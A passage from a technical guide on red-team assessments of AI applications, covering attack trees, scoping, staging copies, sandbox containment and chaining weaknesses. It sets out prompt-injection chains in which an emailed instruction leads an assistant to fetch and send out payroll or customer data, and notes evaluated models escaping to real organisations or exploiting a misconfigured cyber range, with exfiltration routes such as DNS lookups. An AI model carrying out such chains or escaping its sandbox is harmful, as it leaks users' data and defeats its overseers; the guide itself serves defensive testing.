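A missing branch is more serious than any of these. In the healthcare tree, the attacker needs one of the five footholds even to inject text through an outside source. But EchoLeak started with an email from a stranger who had no login, stolen key or access to anyone's computer. If the tree included a sixth precondition for an outsider who plants text in something the assistant reads, and analysts rated it as an easy remote attack, hardening the original five would lower the path's score only to 2.22 instead of 1.62. The company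 would have spent money on five defences that do nothing against that outsider.

Scores of this kind don't help much with choosing between paths either. Of the 15 branches the paper scores across its three trees, 13 scored exactly 7.5 before any defences. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that they chose attacks an outsider can easily reach and gave every harm the same high impact rating. They advise using the scores to compare defences and the tree to find weaknesses. That seems right, and the tree is more valuable for planning a test.

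### Selecting the paths to test

Choosing the paths requires judgement, but the tree makes the choice easier to explain. A sensible first rule is to test at least one path to every harm on the list, so that the easiest harm to test does not take up all the time. Among the paths to the same harm, those that begin with something the company cannot prevent deserve priority. For example, it cannot stop strangers from sending email or, if anyone may register, attackers from having accounts.

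Links that several paths share are also worth testing early. In the workplace assistant, paths to at least two of the four harms depend on the missing ownership check, so one test covers them. The healthcare trees also have shared links. For example, stealing a user's session can lead to both altered medical advice and leaked records.

Testers also want to find out whether existing controls work, whereas someone buying defences wants to know where a new one would help most. A path that is wide open needs repair more than testing. Testers' time is better spent on checks that the company relies on but nobody has tried to break, especially if blocking a whole path depends on one of them. For instance, Paperclip's developers relied on a permission check for creating companies, but the import function bypassed it.

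Once the tree exists, planners can use checklists to find what it lacks. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. OWASP recommends it as a starting point for such work, along with NIST guidance and STRIDE, a list of six general threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Planners can go through ATLAS and check whether each technique is in the tree. If one is missing, they should either write down why it cannot apply or add a branch. According to Cyber Security News, the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of ten risks has an appendix that maps each risk to ATLAS and to MITRE's catalogues of conventional attacks and software weaknesses, which should save some work. The conventional catalogues matter because Paperclip's faulty import was not an AI problem.

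You can use a checklist to confirm that a technique is in the tree, but not that it is in the right place. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew on ATLAS, the OWASP list and STRIDE, and their tree includes injection through outside sources, but they are wrong about what the attacker must do first. To catch such errors, someone who did not draw the tree should try to find another way to reach each harm.

### What the testers may touch

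Published methods differ on how much infrastructure a test should cover. OWASP's guide makes infrastructure one of its four areas of testing, including the components that host models, answer requests and store data. Damiris limits Anvil Secure's assessments to the customer's own software and model configuration, and excludes the cloud infrastructure that the provider manages. Snyk, which also sells such tests, includes the surrounding infrastructure in its service description.

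The disagreement is partly about who owns what. Cloud providers secure the machines and services they run, and customers secure what they build and configure on them. A customer has no right to let testers attack the provider's machines, so Anvil Secure's exclusion is reasonable and sometimes unavoidable. But the customer chooses its cloud accounts' permissions, its network rules and where it stores keys. In the chains described above, most of the damage at the hosting level depended on settings and software that the customer controls. Damiris lists the agent's permissions and credentials among the things his company examines, but doesn't say whether that includes every cloud setting. A client should therefore make sure the contract names the accounts, rules and storage areas that the testers will check, rather than relying on the word "infrastructure".

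OWASP's guide has a different drawback for somebody who wants a security test. OWASP calls it an introductory primer, and its definition of red teaming also covers bias, toxic language and misinformation. A supplier could follow it in good faith and spend most of the budget testing the model's output. OWASP warns that everyone involved needs to agree on the scope, because people understand "red teaming" differently. It has since released a longer manual with eight phases, listed on its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page. The first phase is planning and scoping, according to NeuralTrust, a security company.

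The company needs to decide how to handle each third-party service separately. The workplace assistant might use a rented model, an outside translation service and a calendar run by another company. The company can ask each owner for permission, follow the owner's published testing rules, or replace the service with an imitation in the test environment. An imitation keeps the testers out of other people's systems, but it behaves only as its builder expects. An imitation of Bing would probably not have fetched an image from an attacker's server, because nobody at Microsoft seems to have had that feature in mind when they allowed images from Bing. It therefore helps to read about what the real service does with the data it receives.

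The client must also choose how much to tell the testers. In a black-box test, they get only what an outside attacker would have. A grey-box test adds some inside knowledge and access, such as diagrams and accounts, and a white-box test adds the source code and configuration. OWASP considers black-box testing unsuitable for some applications. If the model is deeply embedded in business processes, OWASP expects a grey-box or assumed-breach test to be more useful. In an assumed-breach test, the client grants the testers one link in the attack chain, such as a model already under an attacker's influence, and they test what an attacker could do from there.

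A black-box test is meant to show what an attacker could discover unaided, but it is less realistic for AI applications than it may seem. Anyone can read the code of LangGraph, LiteLLM or Semantic Kernel, so testers who are denied it know less than an attacker could. The financial assistant that Palo Alto Networks built disclosed its tools and database structure in conversation. An attacker may also have months to find what a tester has to find in two weeks. Inside knowledge partly makes up for the shorter time, and it lets testers check every place where the code should verify ownership instead of guessing at addresses. A company that also wants to know how much an outsider can discover can reserve the first few days for testing without inside knowledge.

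Testers need the right accounts as much as they need the code. To find a missing ownership check, they need at least two ordinary user accounts, so they can log in as one user and request the other's records. They also need an administrator account, to see what an attacker could do with a stolen administrator session, and an outside mailbox to send the first email from.

All of this should go in a permission document signed by someone with authority over the systems. In many countries, breaking into a computer without permission is a crime even if the intruder means well. OWASP says that scoping should follow the usual standards for authorisation, logging, reporting, communication and handling data afterwards. It adds deconfliction, which means making sure the company's defenders can tell the test from a real attack. The document should name the systems, accounts, dates and forbidden actions,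 and a person the testers can reach if something breaks.

The permission to test a chain must also cover whether testers may involve real employees and what they may do when a test succeeds. SearchLeak and Quarkslab's chain both needed a victim's click, so a contract that forbids deceiving staff rules out those steps unless a colleague who knows about the test plays the victim. If the testers find a working key to the company's cloud account, they may be allowed to use it, only look at its permissions, or only report it. Unless this is settled in advance, a careful tester will stop at the key, and the test won't show what an attacker could do next. The answers depend largely on whether the tests run on the live system or on a copy (see "Building a staging environment that matches production").

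### A path between two contracts

Suppose the company hires one firm to test its workplace assistant and another to test its cloud account. The first contract excludes the hosting, and the second excludes the assistant because the first firm already covers it. The document search should read only project documents, but its cloud account can read every folder, including payroll.

The first firm sends the assistant an email that makes the model request the payroll folder. The search tool passes the request on without checking the folder's name. Because hosting is outside the contract, the company has given the testers a substitute store that holds only project documents, so the request returns nothing. The testers report the missing check as a minor flaw. The second firm notices that the search tool's account has more permissions than it needs, but also calls this minor because only the search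 tool uses the account and no outsider can log in with it.

Neither firm's report mentions that a stranger can obtain the payroll data by sending an email, although each firm did what its contract required and each rating is defensible given what the firm could see.

Someone who read both reports might notice the connection, but only if they knew that the tool in the first owned the account in the second. A company shouldn't count on that. Nagaraja and Bahsi observe that security, software and machine-learning teams often work separately and lack a common vocabulary for threats. Their own scoring has a similar gap, because it leaves out attacks that move from the assistant into other systems.

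The simplest solution is to give both tests to one firm. If that isn't possible, the company can attach the same list of attack paths to both contracts and assign each link, and each handover between links, to one of the firms. In the example, the second firm would start from an assumed breach in which it can choose what the search tool requests. It would then have to find out what the cloud account returns, and would have the payroll folder within minutes.

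Some handovers will be impossible to test, such as those inside a provider's service. The company can still ask the provider what it checks at that point, and can have its own side tested as if the provider's check had failed. The path stays on the list, marked as untested with the reason, so that readers of the final report do not think the attack was tried and failed.

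## Building a staging environment that matches production

Once the planners have chosen the attack paths, they have to decide where to test them. One option is production, the live system. Another is the development environment, where programmers try out changes, but it often has different data, wider permissions and fewer filters than production. A third option is production-identical staging, a separate test copy that matches the live system in every property an attack could depend on. It can have fewer servers than production, because few attacks depend on the number of servers. But it needs the same kind of database, because the attack on LangGraph worked only with some databases.

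| | Live system | Production-identical staging | Development environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Highest, though testers may ask the company to switch off some defences | As high as the match, which somebody has to prove | Low |
| Danger to users | Outages, exposed records, messages to real people | Low if the copy is sealed off and holds no real data | Low, unless it holds real data or working keys |
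| Freedom to attack | Small, because testers must stop before they cause damage | Large, because the company can rebuild whatever breaks | Large, but the results may not apply to production |
| Best use | Confirming single links, testing how staff respond | Trying whole chains | Early tests of new code |

Live testing is riskier for an agent than for an ordinary website. An injected instruction can stay in a mailbox or in the assistant's memory after the testers have left, and the agent may act on it by emailing a real supplier. Some applications also keep learning from what users type. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) notes that hostile prompts could make such a system worse, and recommends that everyone involved discuss beforehand how far it could be restored.

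Some components are too dangerous to attack live. The Center for Internet Security's *Create a Test Bed for Elements Not Typically Tested in Production* gives industrial control systems as an example. Other components are too expensive to copy, and Schellman, a security assessment firm, lists storage arrays and security cameras among these. Most AI applications are software on rented servers, so they are comparatively cheap to copy.

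### What official guidance accepts

The exact wording of the rules matters because a company can pay for a good test that its regulator doesn't accept.

The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for businesses that handle payment cards, allows penetration testers to use "a separate environment that is identical to the production environment" (*Penetration Testing Guidance*, 2015). The tester must ensure that the copy has the same application and network controls, for example by mapping production and comparing the two. The company must then correct any exploitable flaws in production and have the tests repeated. The permission to use a copy covers only penetration tests. In a published answer to a compliance question, the council says that an assessor cannot complete a full assessment before the system is live. For instance, nobody can confirm that the audit logs capture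 the right information if the system isn't operating.

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) leaves organisations to choose between testing on production and non-production systems. It suggests a non-production system when a technique is likely to cause an outage or expose personal data. It also warns that test and production environments usually differ, so testers may miss vulnerabilities.

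FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, is stricter. FedRAMP (2022) does not accept test environments as valid representations of production because they are "rarely identical to the production deployment", and it holds that a production system should be robust enough to survive the test. It makes a limited exception for setting up the multiple customer accounts that some tests need, if the independent assessor confirms that the testing is still effective. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Your Guide to FedRAMP Pen Test Guidance 3.0* omits this exception and summarises the rule as a ban on staging. FedRAMP has since introduced a process called 20x, which Synack says replaces the named annual penetration test with continuous detection of vulnerabilities, so a provider should check which rules apply to it.

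The US General Services Administration also has its penetration tests run against production. According to the change record in its *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2024), this is because the tests should reflect the risks of the system under review.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires some financial companies to run red team tests on live production systems. Article 26, reproduced in Cyberday's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT*, requires a test at least every three years on the live systems behind critical or important functions. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, explains in *Digital operational resilience testing* that the testers imitate the methods of attackers who pose a genuine threat. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets a standard for such tests, and the European Commission drafted its detailed rules to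 mirror TIBER-EU. A bank cannot meet the legal requirement by testing a copy of its systems, but it can use a copy to find and repair flaws first.

The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends considering a staging or development environment when testing in production is difficult, but warns that the results may differ from those in production. It also lets testers choose a different environment for each attack scenario. This suits a full-stack assessment because one attack path may involve destroying records, while another only requires checking a setting in production.

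These bodies mostly agree that copies tend to differ from production. FedRAMP therefore doesn't accept tests run on copies, while the PCI Security Standards Council requires the tester to show that the copy matches. For an AI application that no rule requires to be tested live, the PCI approach seems better, because testers need to repeat attacks many times and follow them to the end. FedRAMP's objection still applies to any copy that nobody has compared with production.

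Live tests can be unrealistic too. FedRAMP has the provider bypass blocking devices for attacks from outside, including web application firewalls, which filter suspicious requests. This reveals flaws behind the firewall, but testers may also find a chain that the firewall would have stopped. They should record every defence the company switches off, even in a live test.

### False passes and false alarms

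If the staging environment doesn't match production, a test can give a false pass, where an attack fails in staging but would work in production, or a false alarm, where it works in staging but would fail in production.

Suppose the workplace assistant's content security policy in production allows images from a partner's site, and that site will fetch any address it receives. If the policy on the staging copy lists only the company's own servers, the browser blocks the image and the testers wrongly conclude that stolen text cannot leave this way. If the staging copy has no policy, the browser sends the text straight to the testers' server, and they report a direct route that production would have blocked.

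Chained exploits are more sensitive than single flaws to mismatches between staging and production, because each link may depend on a different property of the environment. If each property independently has a 95% chance of matching, an illustrative figure, the staging environment has about a 74% chance (0.95⁶) of matching on all the properties in a chain that depends on six, and about a 60% chance for ten. A staging environment that seems nearly right may therefore be a poor place to test a long chain.

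False passes, where an attack fails in staging but would succeed in production, are harder to notice than false alarms. Developers will probably discover a false alarm when they try to fix a flaw that production doesn't have, but a failed attack leaves them nothing to fix. When an attack fails in staging, testers should therefore find out which control stopped it and check that production has the same control.

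The disclosed cases show which properties can matter:

| Chain | What the copy must match | A false pass if the copy | A false alarm if the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Content security policy and the Teams service that fetches addresses | Blocks images from Teams, or imitates Teams without that service | Allows images from any site |
| SearchLeak | Policy that allows Bing, and the moment at which answers become plain text | Displays only finished answers | Never marks answers as code |
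| LangGraph | Checkpoint database | Uses PostgreSQL where production uses SQLite | Uses SQLite where production uses PostgreSQL |
| Paperclip | Deployment mode and registration | Has closed registration | Runs in the mode for a developer's own computer, which treats every request as an administrator's |
| gfuzzer's Bedrock test | Permissions of the application's cloud account | Uses an account that can read only a few test files | Uses a developer's account that can read everything |
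| Claude.ai | Network destinations that the sandbox can reach | Blocks every outside connection | Allows every outside connection |
| Quarkslab | Cookie flags and model version | Sets HttpOnly, or uses a model that won't write the script | Lacks flags that production sets, or uses a more compliant model |

Software versions belong on every such list. LiteLLM changes so quickly that if the staging copy is even one release ahead of production, testers may miss a chain that still works on the live system.

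The property that matters may also be a mistake. SRLabs' *AI Security* describes a company's public AI assistant that ran with debug mode on in Django, a web application framework. Debug mode displays internal details when something goes wrong, and it should be off in live systems. Here it led to administrative credentials and then to the identity tokens that the assistant held, without any attack on the model. A copy built to the intended design would have had debug mode off and passed the test. SRLabs, which sells such tests, points out that this is a single case and doesn't show how common the problem is.

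### Building the copy

The most reliable way to make staging match production is to build both from the same source. Many companies keep configuration files that describe their servers, permissions and network rules, and a program builds the environment from them. They can use the same version of these files for staging and change only names, addresses and keys. They should also install the same packaged application in both environments rather than rebuild it for staging, because a new build may download newer versions of its libraries.

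The model needs the same care. Providers may offer a name that always points to their newest version, so an application can change without anyone at the company touching it. If dated versions are available, production and staging should both use the same one. The team should also copy and record everything else that affects the model's behaviour:

- the system prompt and the descriptions of the tools;
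- settings such as the degree of randomness in the answers;
- classifiers and moderation filters, including those run by the provider;
- the embedding model and the rules for splitting documents in the search.

If the provider offers no fixed version, the testers can run the same saved prompts in both environments at the start and end of the assessment. Because answers vary even when the model hasn't changed, they should compare how often a given behavior occurs over many runs. An old model may also become unavailable, as the one in Quarkslab's case did.

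The staging environment should copy production's roles and permissions, including their errors. An engineer who notices an excessive permission while building it should report the permission but leave it in, because correcting it only in staging hides the flaw. SRLabs describes a support assistant that needs to read only the user's own ticket and some public help articles. The assistant can also read every ticket and the internal wiki, call the interface for managing users, and use a directory token that works outside the application. If staging granted only the permissions the assistant needs, an injection would look almost harmless.

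When a staging environment copies a permission from production, it also needs a stand-in for the data that permission gives access to. If the search tool's account can read the payroll folder in production, staging needs a payroll folder with invented contents. Otherwise the tool's request returns nothing, as in the earlier example of the two contracts.

Even when both environments come from the same files, someone may have changed a live setting by hand. A script should therefore collect the settings from the two running systems and compare them. For the chains above, it would need to cover:

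- content security policies and cookie flags, read from the servers' actual replies;
- versions of programs and libraries;
- the type of each database;
- options such as open registration and debug mode;
- what each account can actually do once all the rules that apply to it are combined;
- which outside addresses each server can reach.

For passwords and keys, the script should compare the type, lifetime and permissions, never the values. It should run before the first attack, regularly during the assessment and at the end, because developers may update production in the meantime. The team then removes or records each difference.

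A script compares only the settings its author thought to include, so the attack paths are the best place to start. For each link in a path, the team can list the settings an attacker would need and make sure the script compares them. Someone other than the person who built the copy should also check it, because the builder could repeat the same misunderstanding when checking. The PCI Security Standards Council makes the tester responsible for ensuring that the copy matches production, which gives the company a second check.

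### What has to be different

The staging environment has to differ from production in its data, credentials and connections to other organisations. An exact copy would contain customers' records and working keys, and an attack on it could do as much harm as one on the live system.

The records in the staging environment should be invented. Scarfone and colleagues suggest test data in place of real personal information, and WithPCI, a guide to the payment card rules, lists synthetic data and masking as ways to keep live card numbers out of test systems. Masking, which replaces the sensitive values in real records, works well for a column of card numbers. It works less well for an assistant that reads emails, because a sentence may reveal somebody's illness without containing a name or number that a program would recognise.

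Each restricted record should contain a marker, a long random string that appears nowhere else. If the marker from one payroll entry turns up in the log of the testers' server, they know which record leaked. A language model asked for a colleague's salary may also invent a plausible figure, which a tester without markers could mistake for a leak. The model is very unlikely to produce a marker by chance, so a marker's appearance shows that the system read the record.

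Invented data tends to be too tidy. In the chain described at the beginning, a colleague had pasted a cloud key into a conversation, and someone inventing test conversations might not think to include one. The team can look through production for the types of secrets people leave in files and messages, then plant equivalents that work only on the staging copy. The amount of data also matters, because an attacker's email competes with other documents for a place in the search results. It will probably come up more often in a mailbox of 200 messages than in one of 20,000.

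The staging environment should have new credentials that work only there. WithPCI reproduces a rule that access controls must enforce the separation between production and pre-production environments. The key the server uses to sign session tokens is easy to overlook. If both environments use the same signing key, production may accept a token that testers obtained in staging.

A staging environment usually has to simulate other companies' services, and a simulation may lack the function that an attack depends on. One remedy is to build the simulation from the real service's documentation and include every function that sends requests elsewhere. The staging network can resolve the domain names of outside sites to the simulated versions, so the company doesn't have to rewrite its content security policy. Testers can also run their "attacker's server" inside this network, where it can receive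 stolen markers without anything reaching the internet.

### The register of differences

The remaining differences belong in a register, which records what each one could hide or exaggerate and how the testers will deal with it. The register for the workplace assistant might look like this:

| Difference | Possible effect on the results | How to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 invented emails instead of a large real mailbox | Exaggerates how often the search finds the attacker's email | Send a harmless marked email to an employee who has agreed to take part and ask ordinary questions in production |
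| Simulated translation service | Hides a function that fetches outside addresses | Ask the provider; with its permission, send one request containing an address that belongs to the testers |
| Separate cloud account | Hides permissions that the company grants across all its systems | Export the live account's permissions and compare them |
| Different site name | Hides a cookie that production shares with the company's other sites | Log in to production with a test account and read the cookie's settings |
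| Separate account with the model provider | Hides or exaggerates the effect of moderation | Compare the settings and run the same harmless prompts through both accounts |
| A colleague plays the victim | Gives no estimate of how many employees would click | Leave open and state this in the results |

The register protects the testers as well as the client. "We could not get data out" is a much weaker claim if the reader knows that the translation service was simulated. If the register runs to several pages and touches every important path, the company should improve the staging copy before paying anyone to attack it.

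Small checks in production can then cover what staging misses. Appsecco's *AI red teaming for LLM applications* recommends the same order, with a representative staging environment first and carefully limited tests in production later. Appsecco sells such tests, but the advice follows from what each environment is good for. Testers can use staging to find out whether the links in an exploit chain connect, then check whether each link also exists in production.

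For instance, a tester can check for the missing ownership test by logging in to production with one test account and requesting a second test account's conversation, which contains only a marker. If the server returns it, the flaw exists, and the test hasn't exposed any employee's conversation. To check whether the page runs scripts from an answer, the tester can use a script that displays one word in the tester's own browser. The tester can do both checks without running the whole chain.

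*Testing Production Systems Safely* (Türpe and Eichler, 2009) groups the precautions for live tests into the choice of test cases and techniques, the partial isolation of subsystems, and organisational measures. For the assistant, testers could choose test cases that only read data, and only the testers' own. They could isolate email by sending the test account's messages to a closed mailbox. Organisational measures include telling the people who run the system and agreeing on a time. Schellman adds that every team the test might affect should have backups of its servers and databases. Scarfone and colleagues note that testers can plan to stop before an action that would cause damage.

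This method leaves some uncertainty because two links may each work in production while something between them, such as a monitoring system that detects the first step, stops the chain. But the company has enough evidence to start repairs if the whole chain works on the staging copy, every link works in production, and the register lists no relevant difference at the handovers between links. Running the full attack on the live system would add risk but little further evidence.

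### When an evaluation reaches real organisations

A staging environment must also contain the attack. In 2026, several AI laboratories disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let their models reach real organisations. SRLabs treats the systems that run such evaluations as agent deployments, with credentials, network access and write access.

Testers in a full-stack assessment may replace the model with a hostile one, let it run code and give it credentials. If the staging environment is connected to the internet, a successful test could then become an attack on somebody else's systems.

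The first rule is therefore to deny all outbound traffic by default and allow only what the test needs. Staging must also match the connections that production permits, since the upload from Claude.ai depended on one. Two separate sets of network rules meet both needs. The inner set exactly copies production's rules and is part of what the testers attack. The outer set surrounds the whole staging environment and sends permitted traffic to simulated services. An attack that gets through the inner rules counts as a success but reaches only a simulated service.

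Indirect routes out of a sandbox are easy to miss. SRLabs warns that a sandbox with no internet access may still reach an internal package registry, where the company stores software for its programmers, and that the registry may itself be connected to the internet. Using a fixed local set of packages with no outside connection avoids this problem. DNS lookups also need to be restricted, because a program can hide data in the domain name it looks up.

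If the application uses a model hosted by an outside provider, the staging environment usually needs one real outbound connection to send prompts to that provider. A relay at the environment's outer boundary can add the test's own API key to each request, reject any other key, and permit only the API functions the application uses. That would block an upload to an attacker's account with the same provider. If production lacks this restriction, testers need a simulated upload function inside the boundary to find out whether the attack would work in production.

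Before the assessment begins, someone should try to break out of the empty environment. A simple program can attempt web requests, name lookups, emails and package downloads from every server, including the simulated services. The rules that isolate the environment are ordinary configuration and can contain the same mistakes as the system under test.

The second rule is to keep live credentials out of the environment. Even if the application has new keys, live ones may remain in copied logs, old configuration files, or installation programs, or on a tester's laptop. The team can search for them before starting. Cloud servers also often provide temporary credentials to any program running on them, so the account behind the staging servers must have no access to production.

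The third rule is independent monitoring. An operator that learns of an escape only when the victim reports it has no chance to intervene, so someone outside the test team should watch traffic at the outer boundary and receive an alarm when anything tries to cross it.

Network traffic alone doesn't show what an agent was doing. SRLabs points out that a network monitor records what crossed a boundary, while the software that runs the agent can also record which tool the agent called and with which arguments. Both records should outlast the agent and be stored where it can't change or delete them. Monitoring should also cover traffic between agents, because they can pass each other instructions or data without anything crossing the outer boundary.

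The fourth rule is to have a stop procedure and to try it before the first attack. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants the parties to agree in advance on the criteria for stopping or continuing and on whom to inform. Criteria for the assistant could include any connection to a real outside address, a live credential found on the copy, or a change in production that nobody can explain. The procedure itself might run as follows:

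1. Cut the outer network connection.
2. Stop the agents and any jobs they have scheduled.
3. Revoke the test credentials.
4. Save the logs and a copy of the affected servers.
5. Check the shared storage, queues and messages that other agents could still read.

The last step matters because, as SRLabs warns, a channel between agents can keep working even after a team revokes its credentials and rebuilds the server that hosted it. SRLabs also asks clients who has the authority to stop an agent and whether anyone has ever used the procedure. The team can answer both questions by rehearsing. It starts a harmless agent that keeps contacting a simulated server, has the person on duty stop it, and measures how long the contacts continue. If that person first has to find a manager with the right password, the team should fix this before running a hostile model.

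## Running the assessment

Once the staging copy is ready and sealed off, the testers can begin. Their work has five steps:

1. Check that the environment behaves as planned.
2. Test each layer for weaknesses.
3. Record what an attacker needs to use each weakness and what they gain from it.
4. Join weaknesses where one provides what another needs.
5. Attempt whole attack paths from start to finish.

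In practice, testers alternate between these steps, because a failed attempt at a whole path often shows which link needs a substitute. But a team that tries whole paths first will struggle to explain its failures, since any of several links could be the cause.

### Checking the environment

Besides comparing settings to see whether the copy matches production, as described earlier, the testers must check that they are starting from the position they planned. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, failed to ensure this in Zero Energy, a simulated company network it built for models to attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a misconfigured router let the models fake connections from inside the network. The models could then reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outer ones,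 so the test couldn't show whether they would have managed that step.

A few harmless requests can reveal such errors. The testers start from the attacker's planned position and try to reach every server that should be inaccessible from there. They send a marked email and confirm that the application's search finds it. They also send one request to the simulated attacker's server and check that it appears in the log. Without this check, an empty log later could mean either that nothing leaked or that the log was broken.

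Missing test data can distort results too. Dingeto and Leeney (2026) found that 12 of their test scenarios in *AgentRedBench* referred to records that nobody had created. Some models reported that the record was missing and others invented one, so their results differed for reasons unrelated to security.

### Testing each layer

The testers then test each layer separately. At the model layer, they put instructions into every source the model reads and count how often it follows them. At the application layer, they check how the application handles an answer that contains HTML, an image URL or a tool call with forbidden arguments. At the API layer, they repeat one user's requests with another user's session, then with no session. At the hosting layer, they log in as each service account and list what it can read, change and connect to.

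Most of these checks give the same result every time. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit*, an article from the security company NVISO, points out that input validation, output filtering, authentication and rate limits stay deterministic in an AI application, so traditional testing still works for them. One attempt is normally enough to show whether the API checks ownership, which leaves more time for repeated attempts on the model. Race conditions are an exception because their results depend on timing, as in SearchLeak.

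### Joining the weaknesses

An ordinary bug report describes a flaw, its severity and a fix. To find chains, testers must also record what an attacker needs to exploit each flaw and what the attacker gains by doing so.

Suppose an online shop has a support assistant. Each email from a customer becomes a ticket. Support staff ask the assistant to summarise tickets, look up orders and send replies. The testers find seven weaknesses:

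| | Layer | Weakness | The attacker needs | The attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Application | Strangers' emails go into the prompt | An email address | Text in the prompt |
| B | Model | The model sometimes follows instructions in tickets | Text in the prompt | Control of tool calls |
| C | API | The order lookup accepts any customer's number | Control of tool calls | Any customer's order record in the prompt |
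| D | Application | The reply tool sends to any address | Control of tool calls, and data in the prompt | The data in an outside mailbox |
| E | Hosting | Order records contain password-reset links that work for an hour | A recent order record | A login as that customer |
| F | Hosting | The stock database accepts commands from any internal server | A way to send requests from an internal server | Control of the stock database |
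| G | API | Error messages show the web server's version | Nothing | A version number |

Weaknesses A to D form a chain that lets a stranger read any customer's orders by sending one email. B and C together meet D's two requirements. Adding E turns the data theft into account takeover.

The testers can't yet link F to anything, but they can look for a way to meet its remaining requirement. If the assistant can preview web links, for example, the preview server might send requests to the stock database. The testers should check G against lists of known flaws and set it aside if its version has none.

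The entries have to match in detail. The reset links in E expire after an hour, so an old order record can't be used to take over an account. An attacker could request a new link on the shop's login page, but a support employee would have to ask for a summary of the attacker's ticket within that hour. The chain therefore works best during office hours, and its description should include that condition.

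Thirty findings give 870 ordered pairs, too many to compare from memory. If everyone uses the same phrases to record what an attacker needs for each finding and gains from it, a spreadsheet can pick out likely matches for a tester to check. The matches may also reveal paths missing from the planners' attack tree.

Even if the links match on paper, the testers still need to test the whole path by sending the email and doing nothing by hand between the links. That single email must contain the instructions for both the lookup and the reply. The application may shorten long tickets and cut off the second instruction, or a filter may block a reply that contains an order record even though it let a harmless test reply through. If the attempt fails, the testers note where, look for a substitute for the failed link, and test the later links from an assumed-breach start.

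### Assumed-breach starts

In an assumed-breach test, the testers start as if one link in the chain has already succeeded. Otherwise, they might spend two weeks trying to get an email past an injection filter and never examine the order lookup. An attacker with better wording might get past the same filter a month later.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes using this method on AISI's own cloud platform. AISI attacked a staging copy and assumed the intruder already had an ordinary researcher's access to a developer's virtual machine. From there, AI models found a misconfiguration that let them raise their own privileges and reach other users' data without any action by those users. AISI's engineers could follow the five-step attack but found it unintuitive, and they thought a routine review would probably have missed it. AISI has since fixed the flaw.

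For the support assistant, testers could start with control of the model's output, with a support employee's session, or with the ability to run code on the agent's server. Each starting point lets them test what lies beyond a different trust boundary.

The testers must state in the final report that the results are conditional. "An attacker who controls the model can read any order" doesn't mean that an outsider can gain control of the model. The testers need separate evidence about that link, because it was given to them. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will test the next version of Zero Energy from one position outside the network and one inside.

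### Replacing the model with a stand-in

Testers can simulate control of the model by replacing it with a stand-in. An application usually sends its prompt to a web address and receives text in return, so testers can redirect it to a small program that ignores the prompt and returns hostile output they have prepared. For the support assistant, the output could be a request for a stranger's order, a reply to an outside address or a script inside an answer.

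The stand-in returns the same output every time, so developers can repeat the tests after each change to the application. It also removes the model's refusals, which might otherwise hide a missing check. For example, if the model refuses 99 of 100 malicious requests, the order lookup seems safe to anyone who tries only a few.

The stand-in has to deliver its output the way the real model does. If it returned each answer all at once, testers would miss a flaw like the one in SearchLeak, where the browser acted on an image while Copilot was still writing. A stand-in for an agent must also respond to each tool result, for instance by copying the order record into the next call. Testers can program these replies or type them by hand.

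If the order lookup rejects every request for someone else's record, the testers have good evidence that better prompts won't get an attacker those records through the lookup. If it returns the record, they need the real model to find out how often an attacker could get the model to make such a request. Tests with the stand-in can't measure this. They also can't measure how well the application's prompt filters work, because the stand-in ignores its input.

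Tests with the real model should use the same settings as production. NVISO says that a fixed random seed and a temperature of 0 (which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words) can make repeated runs more consistent. This helps developers compare two versions of an application, but an attacker faces the production settings, where the success rate may be different.

### Estimating how often an attack works

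An attack that works in 2% of independent attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, by the formula given earlier, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

By the same formula, the testers need 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing that 2% weakness at least once. With ten attempts, they have only an 18% chance.

An attack that fails every time in testing may still work occasionally. If its true success rate is p, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so after 100 failures testers can rule out rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. The rule of three puts this upper limit at roughly 3/n after n straight failures. At a 3% success rate, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, so 100 failures are weak reassurance for an application with no limit on prompts.

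Testers should set the number of attempts in advance and complete them all, even if the first one works. Stopping at the first success shows that the attack is possible but gives a poor estimate of how often it works. Van Tuyl likewise advises repeating attacks and recording the conditions in which they succeed, because a single reproduction is little evidence of reliability. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that a success rate applies only to the session in which it was measured and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it. It suggests running the test several times to get an approximate benchmark.

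These calculations assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success, but real attempts often share a cause of failure. Suppose the testers choose five wordings at random from a larger collection and send each one 20 times. If all 100 attempts fail, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that no more than 45% of the collection works, because they sampled just five wordings. They therefore usually learn more from varying the wording than from repeating it.

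Attackers also learn from failure. If a filter rejects the word "password", the attacker can ask for "sign-in details" instead. A fixed list of prompts, even a long one, is therefore a poor test of how an application handles an attacker who adapts.

### AgentRedBench

Dingeto and Leeney, of the software company StackOne Technologies, built AgentRedBench to measure how agents that use business services such as Gmail, Salesforce and Jira handle attacks that adapt. It has 215 main scenarios across 24 services, all of them simulated, so no attack reaches a real account.

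Each run has four stages. An attacking model writes malicious content for the scenario, such as a note in a customer record. A program places the content in the simulated service. The agent under test then carries out a harmless request from its user and reads the content along the way. Finally, another model reads the record of the run and judges whether the attack succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. If the attack fails, the attacking model receives the judge's comments and can try again, for up to five attempts in all.

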